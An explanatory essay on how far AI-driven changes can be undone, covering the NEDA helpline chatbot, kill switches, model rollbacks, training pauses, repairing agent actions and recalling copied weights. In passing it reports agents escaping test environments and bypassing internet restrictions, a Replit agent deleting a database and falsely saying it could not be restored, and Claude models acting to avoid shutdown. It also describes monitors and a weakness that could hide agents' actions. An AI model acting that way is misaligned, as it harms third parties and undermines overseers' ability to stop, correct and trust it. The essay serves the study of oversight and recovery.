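# Kinds of reversibility: what can and cannot be undone after AI-driven change

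## What it means to undo a change

Reversibility is the degree to which people can stop a change and undo its unwanted consequences. Environmental economists, lawyers and philosophers of technology have studied the idea for decades, mostly in relation to endangered species, climate change and nuclear waste. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because an organisation that adopts an AI system usually makes other changes too. It may let staff go, drop old procedures and steer the public towards a new service. Switching the system off leaves most of those changes in place.

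The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, went through a small version of this in 2023. On 31 March its board chair told its five helpline staff that the charity would wind the line down and expected a "transition to Tessa", a chatbot, around 1 June. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the staff had told NEDA about their new union only days before. NEDA's leaders denied any link, pointing to calls, texts and messages that had more than doubled with the pandemic. Tessa then gave out weight-loss advice, and Michigan Public (2023) attributed this to AI features added after the original design. NEDA took the chatbot offline, which according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023) was less than a week after it announced the replacement. It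 had already closed the human-staffed line, according to WFDD's *Eating disorder helpline takes down chatbot after it gave weight loss advice*. Taking the chatbot down did not by itself reopen the line, rehire anyone or reach the people who had read the advice.

### Stopping and undoing

NEDA could stop what it had started but had no quick way to undo it. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) treats a technology as reversible only if a society can stop developing and deploying it and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. Those outcomes may be material, institutional or symbolic, and symbolic outcomes include the values and stories that grow up around a technology. Bergen was extending the work of the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who considers the ability to stop one condition of any responsible experiment with technology on a society. "Reversal"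 here always means both stopping a change and undoing its unwanted consequences.

Stopping can be the harder half of undoing a change, even where a technology barely exists. Bergen examined the American plan to bury high-level radioactive waste deep underground, which a National Research Council committee recommended in 1957. Plans for a pilot site at Lyons, Kansas, failed in the early 1970s. In 1977 President Carter halted the reprocessing of spent fuel, which left more waste that would stay radioactive for longer, and made burial look more urgent. Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, and the Obama administration gave up on that site in 2011. After half a century of effort, the country had no working civil repository, but burial was still the official policy.

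Bergen explains this with an idea from the economic historian Paul David. A decision about where to put resources creates a small irreversibility whenever undoing it would cost something. These decisions interlock, so undoing one means undoing others. Many, such as a licensing rule, a preferred method of assessing risk, or an agency's long-standing commitment, involve no physical construction. Enough of them can keep everyone on one path. Bergen's evidence is a single national history, and he concedes that nobody can prove what the agencies would have done with a better alternative. But he points out that alternatives were scarce partly because money and attention had gone to burial.

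The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency makes a distinction about nuclear waste that is useful in other fields too. It uses "reversibility" for the ability to change or reverse decisions during a repository project, and "retrievability" for the ability to get the waste itself out again. A board can reverse a decision in one meeting, but getting the object back is separate work and may already be impossible by then. NEDA's directors could have voted to keep the helpline on the day the chatbot Tessa failed, but they would still have needed to find people to run it.

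Both abilities weaken as a repository fills. Each step adds to the cost of undoing the earlier ones, as crews seal the packages in and backfill the tunnels. Final closure, perhaps a century after the first waste goes in, ends any realistic prospect of either. Bergen reports Yannick Barthe's objection that, as retrieval gets harder, people become more likely to want the waste back, either to use as fuel or because of a leak nobody predicted.

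Bergen lists four ways to undo consequences, ordered by how close each comes to a true return. A polluted lake can illustrate them.

- Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the system's own workings repair the damage. The factory stops discharging and the river flushes the lake clean.
- Reconstruction also removes the source, but people then have to rebuild the earlier state themselves. They dredge the sediment and restock the fish.
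- Containment leaves the source where it is and shields people from it. The council fences off the lake.
- Compensation pays the victims when even containment fails. The fishermen get a cheque.

What remediation cannot fix should go to reconstruction, and so on down the list, though a real clean-up will usually mix them. Bergen wants designers to aim for the top of the list from the start, because a technology that wasn't designed for remediation will seldom allow it later. He classes burial as containment, and thinks it closes off better options because waste set in glass behind rock is very hard to reach if a treatment is found. One possible treatment, partitioning and transmutation, might cut the waste's lifetime to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. It would also need a large infrastructure that could prove just as hard to abandon, so gaining on one of the two conditions may mean losing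 on the other. He is also wary of calling a technology more reversible because it comes with compensation, which may well be owed but doesn't remove the source of the problem.

### Exact and functional restoration

Bergen's list ranks ways of returning to an earlier state but doesn't specify how close to that state a return has to be. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defined reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". A charity that plans to restore its helpline for people with eating disorders next year, but leaves it unstaffed this year, would meet only half of this definition, because callers need someone to talk to while the service is being rebuilt.

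In Verbruggen's account, reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its impacts last, what it costs to revoke, and how far something else can substitute for what was lost. The second variable, the reversal cost, is everything that someone must spend or give up to undo the change, at the date of undoing it. The definition includes the date because the cost changes over time. Rehiring a team a week after dismissing it takes a few phone calls, but two years later it takes recruitment and training. Reversal time is a separate measure of how long it takes from the decision to reverse until the restored function works.

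Verbruggen says that whether a thing can be substituted depends on how much weight people give to its strict identity compared with what it does. Exact restoration brings back the very thing or state that existed before, while functional restoration brings back what the earlier thing did, by the same means or by others. Functional restoration is enough for a courier firm that loses a van, because any van of the right size will do. A family whose house has burned down can live in another one, but it will not regard the new house as the one it lost.

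The same loss can be replaceable for one person and irreplaceable for another. For most people who wrote to NEDA's helpline, a trained listener at another charity would probably have been an adequate replacement. Someone in the middle of a long exchange with one particular worker might have disagreed, and for the five workers themselves, only getting their own jobs back would have counted. Verbruggen holds that, once the degree of substitutability is given, one can measure how revocable an action is by its cost over time. Somebody must therefore make a value judgement about what counts as a replacement before calculating the cost, and two people who judge this differently will honestly report different reversal costs for the same event. This may be why he finds cost–benefit analysis useful for simpler decisions but unreliable for complex ones, where the trade-offs are not in money.

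### Reversible for whom

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) observed that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. If Jones spends the afternoon playing tennis, he can never spend that afternoon working. Yet with unlimited time, energy and money, people could undo the effects of almost any change. A definition of "irreversible" that covers everything or almost nothing doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

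Sunstein asked what people are worried about when they call a change irreversible. Sometimes they want to keep a choice open while they learn more. A buyer of land with gold under it may not intend to dig at today's costs, but owning the land preserves the option to dig later, which is worth paying for. A charity pays for a similar option when it keeps two experienced people on its payroll during a chatbot trial. At other times people worry that a loss is different in kind from whatever might replace it, as with an extinct species. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applied both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics. The two ideas match Verbruggen's variables fairly well. Option value corresponds to reversal costs that may rise, and distinctiveness corresponds to a lack of substitutes.

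Neither idea fixes the scale on which to judge reversibility, so it helps to define it relative to a particular party. A change is reversible for someone if they can undo it with the means they have, within a span of time that matters to them. Suppose a plantation company fills in the swamp from which a village draws water in the dry months. A crew with earth-movers could dig it out again, but the villagers can hire neither the crew nor the machines. For them the change is irreversible, even though the soil is movable in principle and the landscape will recover over some thousands of years. A national government might be able to restore the swamp. Similar thresholds exist at each level, where individuals can no longer reverse a change but a community can, or where a community cannot but a state can.

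A little notation makes the point sharper. Write *C*(*t*) for the reversal cost at date *t*, *M*(*t*) for the means a party can command at that date, *T*(*t*) for the reversal time, and *H* for the period within which getting the function back would still be of use to that party. The change is reversible for the party at date *t* when

*C*(*t*) ≤ *M*(*t*) and *T*(*t*) ≤ *H*.

Reversibility can therefore disappear without any rise in the cost of undoing. Suppose an office could rebuild its old department for €1 million, this year or next. It can find €1.2 million this year but only €0.8 million next year, after its budget has shrunk to match the automated operation. The change is then irreversible for that office. Whole societies could lose the means to undo changes in the same way under gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small transfers of work and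 decisions to AI, without a takeover. The inequality is a simplification, because much of *C* may be goodwill, attention or political capital, which are hard to add together.

On this definition, a company can call a change reversible while the people living with it call it permanent, and both can be right. That is a reason to always specify which party is meant, and to be suspicious when the party with the most money makes that choice.

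"Irreversible" also means different things in different fields. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and identified what the word applies to in each and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. In the thermodynamic sense, a data centre's release of heat into the air is irreversible because the heat will not spontaneously concentrate again. In the medical sense, a surgeon who calls a nerve injury irreversible means that no treatment will restore the patient's hand. In the economic sense, a finance director who calls spending on a building irreversible means that the firm could not recover its money by selling the building. All three senses can appear in one argument about AI, and a speaker who shifts from the economic sense to the medical one treats a poor investment as if it were a permanent injury.

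*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a systematic review by Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues published in January 2025, found that 74.7% of the articles that use these terms substantively don't explicitly define them. Some authors use "irreversible" categorically, to mean a final end, and others use it relative to a scale of time or space. For example, a glacier that would take a thousand years to regrow is irreversibly lost on the scale of a human life but recoverable on a longer one.

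### Decisions that are easy to correct

So far we have assumed that somebody already knows the change was a mistake, but people usually find out late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar of technology David Collingridge called the resulting problem the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people could change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to redesign, but nobody could have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see these problems, but other technologies had grown up around the car, and changing it meant changing many of them too.

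Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, quoted in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it quickly and at little expense. Unlike Bergen and Verbruggen, he considers how hard it is to discover a mistake. Tessa's mistakes were easy to discover: Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked the chatbot how it supported people like her. To find out whether closing the helpline was a mistake, someone would have to learn what became of people who no longer had a line to call, which testing the chatbot would not show.

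Croy objects to this advice because correctability costs money, and how much of it a developer should buy depends on how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge's own premise is that nobody can predict this early on. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have priced a system for monitoring it either. The advice therefore gives the least guidance early on, when it is supposed to matter most.

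Collingridge had a partial reply. He thought one could judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without forecasting what will happen to it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Anyone can check for these before a project begins. Where the cost of a remedy is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since there is less to lose if they turn out to be wrong. These criteria seem enough to rank two designs by how hard they would be to correct, but they don't tell a buyer how much extra to pay for the more correctable one, so Croy's objection still holds on that point. Croy recommends only that developers always keep some correctable options among the alternatives they pursue.

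### Four kinds of reversal

A change that comes with an AI system affects several parts of life at once, and undoing it takes different work in each. NEDA's helpline can illustrate all four kinds of reversal. The examples below describe what each would have required and do not claim that the charity attempted any of them.

Physical reversal means stopping machines and software and undoing their direct effects. For Tessa, this required little more than taking it offline, because it only sent messages. If it had also booked appointments or deleted case notes, someone would have had to cancel the bookings and recover the notes.

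Economic reversal means ending reliance on a system by replacing the service it provides. People with eating disorders still needed support. An agreement with another charity to take their messages would have replaced the service without any former employees returning to NEDA.

Institutional reversal means restoring the authority, staff, procedures and accountability of an organisation or public body. For NEDA, that would have meant hiring and supervising helpline workers again, having a procedure for suicidal callers at night, and deciding who is responsible for bad advice. It would also have meant restoring the staff's new union, because they had formed it before the announcement.

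Epistemic reversal covers both withdrawing information that has spread and regaining knowledge or skill that people have lost. Once a user has read a list of dieting tips, a correction can at best compete with it. Much of what five experienced workers know about keeping a frightened person talking isn't in any manual, so their organization loses that knowledge when they leave.

Success in one of these can slow another. Once a contractor is answering the messages, the charity is under less pressure to rebuild its own team. Bergen noticed something similar with nuclear waste, where provisions for retrieval made burial easier to accept and the search for alternatives less urgent.

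### Questions to put to a proposed reversal

"We can always go back" is therefore an incomplete claim, and answering a few questions will either complete it or show that it is unfounded. The table gives illustrative answers for two plans that NEDA could have considered after withdrawing the chatbot.

| Question | Reopen the old helpline | Refer people to another charity |
|---|---|---|
| What state do people want back? | The staffed line as it stood in March 2023 | Access to a trained listener |
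| Exactly or functionally? | Close to exactly: same team, same procedures | Functionally |
| For whom? | Users and the five workers | Users only |
| By when? | Before the workers take other jobs | Within days, since some users are suicidal |
| At what cost? | Salaries, supervision and a public change of course | A fee, and dependence on another organisation |
| How would anyone measure success? | Workers back in post, and messages answered at the earlier rate | Share of people who reach a trained listener, and how long they wait |

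The question about the earlier state is harder than it seems. By NEDA's own account, demand had more than doubled and was straining the helpline before anyone mentioned a chatbot, so restoring the service exactly as it was in March 2023 would have restored the overload too. A proposal should say which earlier date it uses as its baseline and why.

Each kind of reversal has to be measured differently, and physical reversal is usually the easiest to measure. Anyone could confirm in a few seconds that Tessa was offline. But NEDA could only have checked whether people in distress were reaching somebody competent as often and as quickly as before if it had recorded waiting times and outcomes while the old line was still running.

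## Switching off a system and undoing its actions

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, is harder to switch off than a chatbot like Tessa. It can change records or spend money before anyone steps in. A large company may also have thousands of agents running at once, and physical reversal then begins with finding the right one to stop.

People can stop a single task, withdraw a release, pause a company's training or deployment, or try to stop every copy of a model, no matter who runs it. Each requires a different kind of authority and leaves something running.

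### Stopping one task

The person who started a job can usually end it, and so can a monitoring program with the right permissions. OpenAI has built a central switch for the models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes a fairly simple mechanism. Each job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the engine refuses the request. The delay occurs because the engines reuse a recent permission for a short time instead of checking every time. Model output also stops if Control Room breaks down.

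The rest of the job may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. Staff therefore don't have to rely on a misbehaving job to shut itself down properly, though a command the model issued a minute earlier could still finish.

The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. In an account of its August 2026 safeguards, OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On that schedule a stop could take an hour, and the switch would account for about 1% of that time.

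On 20 September 2026, OpenAI staff ended a training run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged an alert. An agent in the run had got around the company's internet restrictions, and the run did not stop automatically as staff expected. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), this caused confusion about whether it should have stopped.

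Customers' tasks can stop in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published as the company prepared to release its Astra model, describes what happens when a monitor flags an agent's behaviour. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action before the agent continues. When another company's software is calling the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. An interruption can also create new work. If an agent stops after moving half of a firm's files to a new folder, someone has to work out which files it moved.

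### Withdrawing a release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the earlier version back overnight and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected paying users to have it later on 29 April.

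The rollback restored the software almost exactly, and it was quick because OpenAI still had the earlier version. It did not undo the effects of conversations people had already had with the chatbot. Anyone who had resigned from a job because the chatbot praised the idea would still have been out of work after the rollback.

Governments can order a withdrawal too, but the operator can limit it to certain users only if it can identify them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. On 12 June, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026)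 explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to *Claude Fable 5 Update* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply just before 9:58 pm, and the next attempt, a minute later, failed. The withdrawal therefore reached him a little over four and a half hours after the order. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, as Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026) noted.

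When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, Anthropic had added a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, and any request it blocked went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Many subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access. This was a functional restoration for most users, but perhaps not for programmers whose ordinary debugging kept triggering the classifier.

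It is also unclear how much risk the withdrawal removed. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, other models with the ability that had alarmed the government were still on sale after the order.

Stopping before release avoids most of this. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). No outside customer had built anything on Astra, so none had to find a substitute, and the delay mostly burdened OpenAI itself. Even a small internal release, however, gives a developer something to withdraw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its own staff's access to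 a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure. It restored limited access only after adding tests and monitoring.

### Pausing a company's training

Withdrawing a product doesn't stop its developer from training the next one. OpenAI chose to pause some training twice in 2026. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its agents broke out of a test and got into other organisations' systems. The company paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It waited longer before allowing larger runs of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The paused large run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

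OpenAI continued other research, work on customer products and smaller training runs while its largest training runs remained on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate excludes the engineering work on new safeguards, which OpenAI said had also come at "great cost".

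The incident of 20 September led to the second pause, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, took as a sign that the upgrades after July had been insufficient. This pause was broader than the first, and OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. It also said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company itself judged when to stop and when it was safe to start again. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research separately reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year.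 OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A pause stops further training but doesn't undo earlier training, which remains in the model's weights. A pause therefore leaves the least to undo if it comes before a run begins. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining for its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller internal research continued and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

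Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he had himself recommended 60 to 90 days. During the wait, engineers may find a fault before they use the model to write code or choose training data for the next one. If they find it later, withdrawing the faulty model does not remove the code it wrote or the data it chose.

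### Stopping every copy of a model

An order to one company was enough to switch Fable 5 off for everyone, because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic or a few cloud companies controlled. After a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, no one can switch the model off for everyone, and each holder has to stop running it separately. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, Altman gave this as a reason for caution when he postponed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, saying that the company could not recall the weights once they were out. A government can ban people in its jurisdiction from running a model, but stopping it worldwide would require many governments to do the same and some way of finding the copies.

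### Undoing what an agent has done

Once an agent has stopped, each of its actions has one of three outcomes. A rollback puts data back to a saved state, as if the action had never happened. A compensating action, such as a refund, leaves the original action on record and offsets its effect with a new one. For some actions there is no remedy. (Compensation in Bergen's list, a payment to victims, is something different.)

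A system that has made a mistake is a poor source on whether anyone can undo it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted a database without permission. The agent then produced a message that restoration was impossible. A Replit spokesman told IT Brew, for its article *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the agent had made this up, and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. Lemkin got the data back from checkpoints, which are copies that Replit's system had saved along the way, but he would have lost it if he had accepted the message.

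In a hypothetical case that combines the three outcomes, a letting agency uses an agent to update its tenants' accounts for the new year. The agent misreads a column. By the time an employee stops it at 9:40, it has made 300 database changes, paid 2 repair bills the agency had already paid, and sent 12 emails telling tenants that their leases will not be renewed.

The agency has a snapshot of the whole database from 9:00. Restoring it would reverse all 300 of the agent's changes within minutes, but it would also wipe out 45 correct changes that employees have made since then. The database keeps a log of old values, so staff can instead reverse the agent's changes one at a time. A colleague has since edited 20 of the 300 entries. Restoring the old values there would erase her work, so somebody has to compare the versions by hand.

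| What the agent did | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 280 changes to entries that nobody has edited since | Rollback from the log | Same as before, within minutes |
| 20 changes to entries that a colleague has edited since | Comparison by hand | Correct by the afternoon |
| Payment of €900 | Refund from the contractor | Money back the next day |
| Payment of €400 | Refund request to a contractor that has gone out of business | Money lost |
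| 11 emails to tenants who were at work | Correction an hour later | Some worry and some angry replies |
| 1 email to a tenant who was already looking at another flat | Correction an hour later | She has signed a lease elsewhere |

How hard it is to reverse an agent's actions depends more on who controls the things it changed than on how many actions it took. The 300 database changes took an employee part of a day to reverse, while a single email led to a tenant losing her home. The agency owns its database and can restore it without asking anyone. A refund needs the contractor's cooperation and money. The agency cannot take back an email that a tenant has read, and she may act on it before the correction arrives. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" feature for agents' changes, made a similar point to IT Brew, warning that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation are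 harder to undo.

If the agency's record of the two payments is in the same database, restoring the 9:00 snapshot deletes that record, even though the money has left the bank. Staff should copy the agent's log before they restore anything, or they may not know what else needs correcting.

Most of these costs depend on decisions the agency made before the agent started. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to a fixed script, which can write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact steps to return to it. CJ Combs, a consultant, described a setup for a cleaning company in which a second agent puts new records in a temporary store, so that an employee can catch an overwrite before it does damage. Similarly, if the letting agency had held all outgoing emails for an hour, its staff could have deleted all twelve before they were sent.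 The delay would have made an action with no remedy easy to roll back, but it would also have slowed the agency's emails every day.

### Effects on other people's systems

In July, during tests of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models gained access to third-party systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI could stop its models, but their actions had mostly affected systems outside its control. It could not inspect or repair those systems by itself, and their owners had to learn what had happened before they could check for damage.

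That work took far longer than the stop. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and published a full technical report in August. Its broader review of its agents' activity was still under way in late October, three months after the incident, and by then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. That number doesn't measure how much damage each organisation suffered. Some may have found none, though they still had to check.

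Some of the effects have no full remedy. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A company can delete an image from its own servers and ask others to do the same, but it can't be sure that nobody kept a copy. Other effects can be countered even though they can't be undone. If an agent has read a password, the owner can change it so that the old one no longer works.

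According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported escapes similar to OpenAI's from test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. If such an attempt succeeds, switching off the agent does little to undo it. A fake account stays open until the site closes it, and anyone who has downloaded the code has to remove it themselves.

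When the agents stop, the work and expense of undoing their actions are only beginning for the organisations they reached, though such an incident can already look finished to the operator. Those organisations had no say in the test that caused the incident.

### Retiring a model and deleting it

Developers also switch models off for ordinary reasons, mainly to save money. Anthropic retires old models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A developer that keeps a retired model's weights can reverse the retirement by loading them onto suitable computers and running the same model again. If it deletes the only copy, it can at best train a similar model. Repeating the training would be expensive and unlikely to produce exactly the same weights.

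In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company acknowledged that retiring a model has drawbacks even when the replacement is better. One is that, in tests, some Claude models took steps to avoid shutdown when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

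The promise keeps retirement reversible for Anthropic, but a customer who has built a product around a retired model depends on Anthropic to restart it. The promise would also lapse if the company ceased to exist, and nobody else could then be relied on to have a copy. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that restarting an old model may take more than its weights, because the software it depended on may also have to be reinstalled, which could be costly. The commenter suggested restarting old models from time to time to satisfy their supposed interest in survival. This would also show whether the stored copies still work.

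If a developer abandons a model because it is dangerous but keeps a copy of the weights, later management could reverse the decision, or someone could steal the copy. Deletion is the better choice when people want a shutdown to be permanent, provided that no other copies exist.

### Signs that a stop is only nominal

A company can have a stop button and a policy that staff should use it, but still be unable to stop much. An outsider can check by asking about the company's rehearsals, inventories, saved states and fallbacks.

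On 20 September OpenAI's automatic stop failed, and staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. Rehearsing a shutdown on a harmless job tests both the mechanism and the staff, so it might have exposed both problems. CIOL noted that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room's 35-second figure and no data on how often staff have used the system, so the figure is still the company's own claim. Willison's timing of the Fable 5 cut-off is better evidence in that he measured it from outside, but it covers only his own access.

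Without an inventory, a stop order reaches only the systems somebody remembers. OpenAI's Control Room gives every research job an identifier, and OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. An ordinary firm would have to list its trial accounts, its scheduled jobs and the AI features inside software it bought for other purposes. But a list of systems doesn't show what each one has done. METR and Redwood found a weakness at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Staff who stopped such an agent would have had an incomplete list of actions to undo.

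Claims that a system's state has been saved are easy to make and fairly easy to check. One useful check is to ask when staff last restored a system from a backup, since a backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete. Another is to ask whether the agent has permission to delete the backups, since a single mistake could then destroy both the database and the means of recovering it.

People are reluctant to switch off a system when nothing is ready to replace it. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days partly because an earlier version was ready to take over, and people who lost Fable 5 still had Anthropic's other models. Control Room can safely block all model output when it breaks down because it governs research, where a few hours' interruption mostly just delays work. A hospital that relied on a model to sort emergency calls could use the same rule only if its staff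 were ready to take over the calls. When NEDA switched off Tessa, it no longer had a staffed helpline to take over.

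## Recalling model weights that have been copied

A developer can switch off the copies of a model that it runs itself. If other people also have the weights, the developer has to get them to delete their copies.

Copied model weights are harder to recall than cars or drugs. Carmakers can trace most owners through vehicle registers, and drug companies can trace a bad batch to the pharmacies that bought it. Owners can't duplicate a car that the recall misses, and missed pills eventually expire. Model weights are files, so anyone who has them can make more copies almost for free. Those copies work without parts or permission from the developer, and nobody keeps a register of them. Recovering 99% of faulty cars removes most of the danger, but recovering 99% of the copies of a model may remove very little, because any missed copy can replace all the others.

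### Who has the weights

Recalling copied weights requires finding everyone who holds them, having legal authority over those holders, and confirming that they have deleted their copies. It also requires dealing with derived models, made by adapting the original or by training a new model on its outputs. How hard a recall is depends mostly on who has the weights.

| Who has the weights | Finding the holders | Legal authority | Proof of deletion | Derived models |
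|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | One company, perhaps with many backups | A regulator or court can order deletion | The company's statement, or an inspection | The company's records should list them |
| The developer and a few licensed hosts | Contracts name them | Contracts, and the law where each host operates | A statement or audit for each host | Hosts can look up versions that customers adapted on their servers |
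| A thief, and anyone the thief supplied | Takes an investigation, and some will hide | Criminal law, for those within reach | Nobody can rule out a hidden copy | Mostly unknown |
| Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model | No complete list exists | Depends on the licence and on any new law | Nobody can rule out a hidden copy | Public ones are findable, private ones are not |

### Orders to delete a model

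The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made several companies destroy models. This remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to make a company that collected data illegally give up the data and anything it built from them. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, over data from Facebook users, and had used it in four more settlements by January 2024. Earlier orders were milder. For example, the FTC let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on data that they had allegedly collected in breach of children's privacy rules (Singer and Goodyear, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021).

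Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. Between 2017 and 2019 it used customers' photos to develop facial recognition, which it also sold to businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC's final order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete, within 90 days, any model developed "in whole or in part" from Ever users' biometric information. The company must also report to the FTC for 20 years.

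In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models. Mintz takes this to show that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the evidence is the company's own report. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC had promised to make the report public. Publication lets outsiders read the company's claim, but they can't check it by inspecting the company's servers.

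The order may also have done the business little harm. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in August 2020, and a Paravision representative said that the company's current model used no data from the app. If so, the company lost its older models but kept the one it was selling. Its engineers also kept anything they had learned from building the older models.

A 2022 order required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to swear under penalty of perjury that they had deleted models built with children's personal information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The threat of prosecution makes lying riskier, but an honest company could still miss a forgotten backup.

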